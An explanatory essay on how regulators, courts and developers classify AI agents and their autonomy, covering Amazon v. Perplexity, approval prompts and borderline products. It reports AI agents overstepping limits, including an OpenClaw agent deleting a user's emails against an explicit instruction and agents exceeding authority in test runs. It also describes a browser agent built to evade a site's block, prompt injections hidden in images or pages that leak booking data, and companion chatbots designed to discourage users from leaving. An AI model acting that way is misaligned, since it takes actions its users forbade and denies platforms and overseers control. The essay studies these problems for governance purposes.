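Singapore's government launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a goal that a user has set. It separates an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people oversee it. Feng and colleagues draw a very similar distinction between agency and autonomy.

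An organisation that follows the framework first assesses the risk by considering whether the agent can write or only read, whether its actions are reversible, and whether it can reach sensitive data. It then limits the agent's tools, decides which actions need a person's approval, tests and monitors the system, and tells users what the agent can do. It also checks that human oversight stays effective.

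In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public in January 2026 for information on securing agents. It described an agent system as at least one generative model with scaffolding software that gives the model tools for taking actions. The request covered systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots and retrieval systems not set up to act autonomously. This line is much sharper than the EU's, but it only set the scope of the comments the center requested.

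The centre announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. That month NIST also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access. Amazon and Perplexity were already arguing in court over whether an agent using a customer's account has to identify itself to the shop.

### What Amazon and Perplexity disagree about

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon.

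In a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that an earlier Perplexity product was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, and that Perplexity agreed to stop. According to Kaba, Amazon found Comet operating inside customers' own accounts in August 2025. Amazon objected and blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block, Kaba wrote. Amazon sued in November 2025.

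Amazon regards the agent as a separate visitor that needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. It compared Comet to online travel agencies that book tickets with airlines, and argued that such businesses should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part. It also argued that it cannot protect customers from a hijacked agent if it cannot tell that an agent is there.

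Amazon's conditions of use define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. The clause ConductAtlas reproduces requires the agent to include its name in every web request and to stay away if Amazon asks. The rule applies whether or not the agent buys anything.

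Perplexity answered that the "only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

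The travel agency comparison fits Perplexity's earlier product better than Comet, because Perplexity held the accounts used to place those orders. A Comet user logs in to their own account, and the agent uses the same links, buttons and stored login as the user. Perplexity's comparison to Safari's autofill is also weak, because autofill does not choose what to buy.

The dispute over identification is partly technical. Browsers send websites text called a user-agent string, and Comet sent the same one as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's own string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. This gives a new browser a good reason to look like Chrome, but it does not explain why Perplexity could not have announced the agent another way, or why it would have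 worked around Amazon's block.

Educated Guesswork also argues that a browser should serve its user, who may prefer an agent that ignores sponsored products. Amazon earns money from those products, so its interest in the "shopping experience" does not fully match the customer's. The security concern is more convincing, because a seller could hide instructions to the agent in a product photograph. Identification would not remove that danger but could help Amazon detect it.

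### What the courts have decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and barred its agents from Amazon while the case continued, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. She followed an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a court held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order a week later.

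At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The court lifted the order on 4 August without choosing between the analogies. Its reasoning had three main steps:

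1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.
2. Perplexity is an organisation, but on the evidence before the court its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.
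3. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The court added that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals for using an AI browser. It distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because that decision focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook.

The court called Comet a "tool" only in the sense that the software is not itself a legal person. Comet is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it clicks and makes purchases. A product can therefore be a highly autonomous agent and still legally be a tool.

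Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. This could cause confusion, because only the first of those needs limits autonomy. The servers run the part of the system that decides where to click, and if relying on them counted against independence, almost any agent that uses a remote model would lack it.

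The decision settles little about how autonomous a system must be before the law treats it differently, because it depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other claims, including tort claims, undecided. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) expects that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers, and perhaps for one that acts with less direction from its user. An agent that starts on a schedule, weeks after its owner's last instruction, would test whether less direction changes the result.

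The ruling also does not establish a right to use an agent on any website. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside McCarthy's article that treating users as the ones who access the site may expose them to claims instead. A customer who never read the terms could breach the contract because of how their browser identifies itself.

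On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint relies on contract law and alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that the court had a wrong account of how Comet works, the August decision may help Perplexity less, because it was limited to the evidence then available.

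Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse, so a shop that can detect an agent can keep it out even if the law treats the agent as the customer's tool.

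### The two train systems under each text

Suppose the retrieval assistant runs on its developer's servers, chooses its own searches and reads a railway's public timetable. The rebooking agent works in the traveller's browser, logged in to their account, and pays without asking. The table applies each text to both systems as if the railway had adopted Amazon's conditions and US law governed its website.

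| Text | Retrieval assistant | Rebooking agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system, not high-risk for this use | The same |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Arguably an agent, but not autonomous | An agent, but not autonomous |
| Singapore's framework | Probably covered, with light controls because it only reads | Covered, with limits on payments and approval for purchases that can't be undone |
| NIST's request on agent security | Outside its scope | Within its scope |
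| Amazon's conditions of use | Must identify itself | Must identify itself |
| Ninth Circuit's reading of the anti-hacking law | The developer may be the one accessing the site | The traveller accesses the site |

The last row reverses the usual order. The retrieval assistant does much less, but its developer's servers contact the railway directly, something Perplexity's servers reportedly did not do. This probably makes no difference for a public timetable, because the Ninth Circuit held in the earlier case *hiQ Labs* that collecting public data is not access "without authorization". It could matter if the assistant logged in from those servers to read the traveller's booking, even without changing anything.

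Under the EU AI Act, the railway would not get the notice that Amazon demands, because Article 50 generally requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and here the agent is interacting with a booking website. If the agent wrote to a railway clerk about a refund, the clerk would probably be entitled to know that it was an AI system.

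## Cases that resist classification

Lawmakers can often avoid deciding whether a particular product is an agent, but people who buy, test or supervise it may have to decide. For some products, the usual criteria give conflicting answers. The table compares six such products on the same five questions. The answers describe typical versions in late 2026, and changing a setting would change some of them.

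| Case | Who starts the run? | Who chooses the next step? | Can it change anything outside the conversation? | What must the user do? | Does it persist between sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deep research | The user | The model, within a plan the user may edit | Hardly, since it mostly reads | Check the report | The report does, but the run ends |
| 2. Coding assistant that asks first | The user | The model, if the user approves | Yes | Approve each command | Files and saved permissions do |
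| 3. Workflow triggered by email | Whoever sends the email | Code, apart from one model step | Yes | Nothing | The trigger stays on, but each run starts afresh |
| 4. Browser agent that stops at payment | The user | The model | Yes, and it can pay after approval | Approve the payment | Depends on the product |
| 5. Always-on personal agent | A timer, a message or the user | The model | Yes | Set it up and answer its questions | Yes |
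| 6. Companion chatbot without tools | The user | The model chooses the words, the user everything else | Only through the user | Talk to it | Yes, if it stores memories |

The always-on agent is the only case where the answer to every question is agent-like. In some of the other cases, people disagree because one is describing a product and another is describing a single run of it, and the disagreement ends once they notice this. In the rest, people disagree about which fact about the system matters, even though they agree on all the facts.

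### Deep research

A search chat looks up a few pages and returns a short answer with links. Deep research takes longer and reads much more. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a version in which the user says what the report should cover and can edit the research plan that ChatGPT proposes. The user can watch the research and interrupt it to change the focus or the permitted sources. Deep research can also read from connected apps such as Google Drive, but it takes no other actions in them.

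Google sells developers a similar system, which *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes differently, as an agent that "autonomously plans, executes, and synthesizes" research. The developer's program sends a question, the agent works in the background, and the program periodically checks whether the report is ready. Nobody reviews the plan unless the developer turns that option on.

Both systems, like a retrieval assistant that writes its own searches, count as agents by Anthropic's test but not by a test that requires write access, at least with their standard tools.

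A product is easier to classify once its configuration is fixed. Google lets developers connect outside tools to its Deep Research agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software and data. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, Google says that accepting any tool definition turns the product from a pure web searcher into a full autonomous agent that can query specialised databases. But querying a database is still reading, and a tool that changed train bookings would better justify the new description. Whether the product can change anything therefore depends on the tools connected in each developer's installation.

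People who know that OpenAI's version chooses its own searches and has no write actions can still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Their disagreement is about what the word means, so more facts about the product won't resolve it.

Read-only access also protects less than it seems to. *ASTELD* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outside services. Deep research that reads both a user's files and the public web has the first two. A web request can sometimes supply the third, because the address can carry information. For example, a hidden instruction on a travel site might get the model to open an address that contains the traveller's booking number. Restricting research to chosen websites, which OpenAI allows, reduces this risk.

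### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. These requests offer little protection if the user approves every one without reading it.

Many developers admit that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about these requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

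Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review can't replace reviewing actions, because a command that reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

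Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

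Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct measure from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. At one point in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

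Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through, so about one in ten would have got past both.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic was arguing for a new default setting. Still, Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who keep manual approval may work on riskier jobs, which could explain some of that gap.

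Users can be careless about approvals, but some prompts also don't give them enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even a careful reader might approve `python3 setup.py`, for instance, because it looks routine, although it runs whatever code is in that file.

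Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which exceeded its authority. When asked about those actions, people in the ordinary approval group allowed 40% of them, while people who had first written their own rules allowed 67%. The second group saw only the actions their rules referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient. However, their rules blocked less overreach overall.

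Most of the difficulty in classifying this case goes away once people say whether they mean the configuration or the run. The configuration requires approval, but in this run the approval had no effect. Both descriptions are accurate, but a buyer would need the first and an accident investigator the second.

A session can also contain more than one kind of approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. The same user may therefore shape the agent's approach but have almost no say over its commands. This fits automation research suggesting that people stay more involved when they help choose what to do, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

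Coding tools that ask before every command are becoming less typical. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so users on those plans now have to choose the setting that asks each time. They can also switch modes in the middle of a session.

### An email that starts a workflow

Suppose a railway receives an email asking for a refund. A program passes the text to a model, which identifies the type of request and the booking number. Fixed code then looks up the delay, pays the refund and sends a reply. No employee sees any of this unless something goes wrong.

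Willison and Anthropic would call this a workflow, but it runs unattended and spends money, which is more than deep research does. Like the calculator agent, it works without supervision but hardly chooses what to do, so how autonomous it is depends on which of these "autonomy" means. The conflict largely disappears when the railway says which meaning it intends.

It is less clear who the user is. The railway's staff built the workflow but do nothing during a run. The customer starts the run by sending an email, perhaps believing that a clerk will read it. Since anyone can send one, a dishonest customer can include text meant to mislead the model. The fixed code limits the damage because it still checks whether the train was late before it pays.

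On many commercial platforms, the label "workflow" doesn't show who chooses the steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes enterprise products, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, as typically workflow builders with "agentic actions within nodes". A company arranges a series of nodes, and a node can contain an agent with its own tools and loop. Two companies' systems on the same platform can therefore differ in who chooses the next step, so classifying either system requires examining what its nodes contain.

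The refund system would need monitoring even if it were called a workflow. If the railway receives 3,000 requests a week and the model misreads 1% of them, 30 customers a week could get the wrong result. An agent handling the same emails might make more or fewer mistakes, but somebody would need to look for them in either system.

### Stopping at payment

A browser agent can log in to the traveller's account, compare trains, choose the 15:10 and fill in the form before it asks for approval to pay. ChatGPT Agent worked roughly this way when the Index's researchers rated it at the end of 2025. The traveller has nothing to do until checkout, when their approval is essential.

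Specifying the configuration doesn't produce a single grade, because it sets different levels of supervision for these actions, so each kind of action needs its own grade. A developer who insists on one grade for the whole run has to base it on either the most or the least supervised step, and a traveller could reasonably want to know about both.

Payment is also an imperfect place for the agent to stop. The 15:10 is cheaper than the 17:40, so the railway may owe the traveller money. If it deducts the change fee from the refund, no payment page appears, and an agent that stops only at payment will replace the ticket without asking. The agent might also accept new conditions or give the railway the traveller's phone number before checkout. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which users get control back only after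 consequential actions have begun or finished.

A better rule for this task would be to stop before the old ticket becomes invalid. That is harder to enforce, because software can detect a payment form more easily than a button marked "continue" that cancels something. The developer could have a second model check each click, as auto mode does for commands, though it will miss some. A shop may object well before any of these points, as Amazon did when Perplexity's agent entered customers' accounts.

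### Assistants that start by themselves

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. By early March 2026, it had more stars (a kind of public bookmark) than any other software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project describes it as a "personal AI assistant", but *ASTELD* classifies it as a platform for autonomous agents.

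Shapira and colleagues explain the two mechanisms that let the model act without a new request. The first is a heartbeat, which starts a turn every 30 minutes by default and prompts the model to work through a checklist stored in a file. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply that the software hides from the owner. Otherwise, the model can answer an email, run a script or message the owner. The second is a scheduled job, such as a summary at seven every morning.

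A traveller could add "look for a cheaper train on Friday" to the checklist. The agent would then check up to 48 times a day, and most checks would find nothing. A single check looks like an ordinary search. The difference is visible only across the whole series, during which the agent might find a cheaper seat at four in the morning and buy it.

Starting without a prompt is weak evidence that an agent is autonomous. A person wrote the checklist, and the timer is ordinary code that works much like an alarm clock. Shapira and colleagues' agents very rarely used the checklist or the scheduler to give themselves more work, and the researchers compared setting up autonomous behaviour to traditional programming with plain-language instructions. An agent that only reads the timetable to write a morning summary is closer to a retrieval assistant than to the refund workflow, even though nobody asks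 for the summary each day.

An OpenClaw agent is harder to classify because it can edit the files that determine its behaviour, including its own operating instructions. In the other cases, people can settle much of the disagreement by specifying the configuration, but an OpenClaw agent can change its configuration, so a correct classification could be wrong within days. Autonomy certificates of the kind proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang would be difficult to keep current, since a change to an agent's prompts calls for renewal. An owner can avoid the problem by making those files read-only, but the agent then loses some of its ability to learn the owner's preferences.

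Another difficulty arose in February 2026 with the agent OpenClaw. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting messages. She could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

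Yue had asked for an assistant but had given the software an agent's permissions. The emails were probably lost because the software dropped Yue's instruction when it condensed a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is poor evidence against that explanation, because Yue's question had just reminded it of the rule. If the agent had only been able to read the inbox, Yue would not have lost any emails, even after the instruction was dropped.

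In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) found the same weakness when they read the source code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents and companions. Some projects enforced limits in code, while others only put them in the prompt. The researchers did not run the systems, so they don't know how often the prompts failed. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

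Other reports of assistants that unexpectedly took action are less reliable. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, says that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that Instinct, a new personal assistant, had sent a harmless email without approval. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) covers a user's claim based on unverified screenshots. Such mistakes are easy to understand, because an assistant that drafts emails and an agent that sends them can look identical until a message goes out.

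People also make the opposite mistake and believe a system is acting when it isn't. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study waited for an agent that had frozen because they thought it was still working. Someone who asks a chatbot without tools to change a train ticket could be similarly misled if it replied "Done", and might not learn that the ticket was unchanged until they got to the station.

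### Companions without tools

Companies design products such as Replika and Character.AI to act as friends, partners or fictional characters. People also turn general-purpose chatbots into companions by giving them a persona and a record of past conversations. A companion without tools can't change a user's train ticket, but it can influence whether the user travels. For example, if the user mentions a trip on Friday and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, the user might stay at home partly because of that reply.

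Feng, Xiao and Shen cite research documenting emotional dependence on AI companions, feelings of obligation towards them, and conversational designs that discourage people from leaving. A companion can therefore greatly affect someone's life even if it fails every test based on tools or write access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence through people as a form of efficacy, so their grades can reflect this effect.

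Even people who agree that the chatbot has no tools can disagree about whether persuading someone counts as acting. If all influence counted, a printed timetable would qualify, since it changes what travellers do. A narrower test would be whether the system adjusts its output to get a particular result, such as a longer conversation. Kenton and colleagues' recommender system, which only displayed content but learned to shift people's opinions, would pass that test. Some companion chatbots might too, depending on how their developers trained them.

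Many companions now have tools as well. Feng, Xiao and Shen compared four companion projects with four assistant projects and found that both had memory, timers and a way to contact the user first. The assistants mainly used these mechanisms to continue tasks. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, and wrote accounts of what the agent had done while the user was away. They could also message the user purely for the sake of the relationship. Users could not tell from the conversation how a particular system handled these things, so anyone classifying it has to learn its purpose and settings from another source.

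The researchers also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These builders understood the mechanisms, and some had written the timer that woke the companion, but they still felt that what it did after waking was its own choice. The interviews show that people can see a system as autonomous while understanding how it works, but not how common this is, because all ten were women found through one social media platform and nine described their companions as romantic partners. The builders' description matches the engineers' criterion quite well, since code starts the run and the model chooses what happens next.

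Regulators are already acting on companion chatbots, although there is no agreement about whether these systems are agents. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions in September 2025, and the next month California passed SB 243, which sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion platforms. Both cover systems identified by the role they play in people's lives.

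### What is being classified

Claude Code shows how much a label depends on the thing it describes.

| Thing classified | Example | What a label can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5 | Very little, since the same model can run a chatbot or an agent |
| Product | Claude Code | The range of things its users can set it to do |
| Configuration | Manual mode, with access to one folder | What it may do without asking |
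| Run | A session in which the user approved 60 commands unread | What happened and who checked it |
| Action | Deleting one file | Who chose it and who could have stopped it |

Researchers don't all grade the same configuration of a platform. *ASTELD* grades the dominant configuration and gives a range where common configurations differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* assessed the most capable version that users could readily set up. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, the dominant configuration probably changed for many users, while the most capable one stayed the same. Only a grade based on the dominant configuration would have risen that week.

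Osmani prefers to set a level for each task and expects engineers to move between levels several times a day. That makes sense for someone planning their own work, but the task may explain less about how much autonomy developers give agents than expected. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation could reflect how individual developers treat particular activities, or measurement error. Two people might therefore use the same product quite differently for the same task.

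The first version of the same survey asked about autonomy using the five user roles, from operator to observer. Testers found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. A certifying body could train its examiners to use the roles consistently, but a company that asks its employees how they use agents may get clearer answers with the simpler scale.

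### Heaps and cut-offs

Borderline cases remain even when everyone is classifying the same thing. The ancient puzzle of the heap, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, shows why. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. Similarly, if a coding assistant asks for approval before each of 100 commands, dropping one request hardly makes it an autonomous agent, but dropping them one at a time eventually leaves a system that runs all 100 commands without approval.

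One response is that this vagueness is harmless. People can talk about heaps without knowing how many grains make one, because most of the things they talk about are clear cases. The philosopher Kit Fine made this idea more precise with a theory in which a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. The rebooking agent counts as an agent on nearly all the definitions in current use. Deep research counts on some and not on others, so on this view "deep research is an agent" is neither true nor false, and there is no further fact for researchers to find that would settle it.

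The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that people cannot know. If so, there is a correct way to classify deep research, but a developer could not use it to set permissions.

William Alston distinguished words that are vague about degree from words that are vague about which combination of conditions is enough, such as "religion". "Agent" is vague in both ways, while "heap" is vague only about degree. Deep research is a borderline case because it takes many steps but changes little. The refund workflow is borderline because it changes a good deal but makes few choices. A threshold for the number of steps therefore wouldn't settle both cases.

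The main objection to tolerating vagueness is that software must either take an action, such as making a payment, or not take it. Someone must decide which actions run and which wait, even if the exact boundary is arbitrary. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, returns to manual approval after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The choice of three rather than four is arbitrary, but the software can't run without a set limit.

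That objection is right about permissions, but it doesn't show that the word "agent" needs a sharp boundary. A developer can require approval for any payment above £50 or any message to a third party, whatever people call the system. These rules also have borderline cases, such as whether holding a seat counts as buying it, but there are fewer of them and the developer can settle them one at a time.

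Legal duties are harder to separate from the word "agent". If a contract or regulation applies to "AI agents", somebody has to decide whether it covers deep research, and the parties may gain or lose money depending on the answer. The drafters can list the properties that matter, such as write access or unattended operation, and say whether one is enough or all are necessary. They should also expect people to work around a precise limit. An agent with a £50 limit per payment could buy an £80 journey as two £40 tickets, so a limit on the total cost of the task would be safer.

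A precise rule can still fail if nothing enforces it. Yue clearly told OpenClaw to wait, but it was still able to delete the emails.
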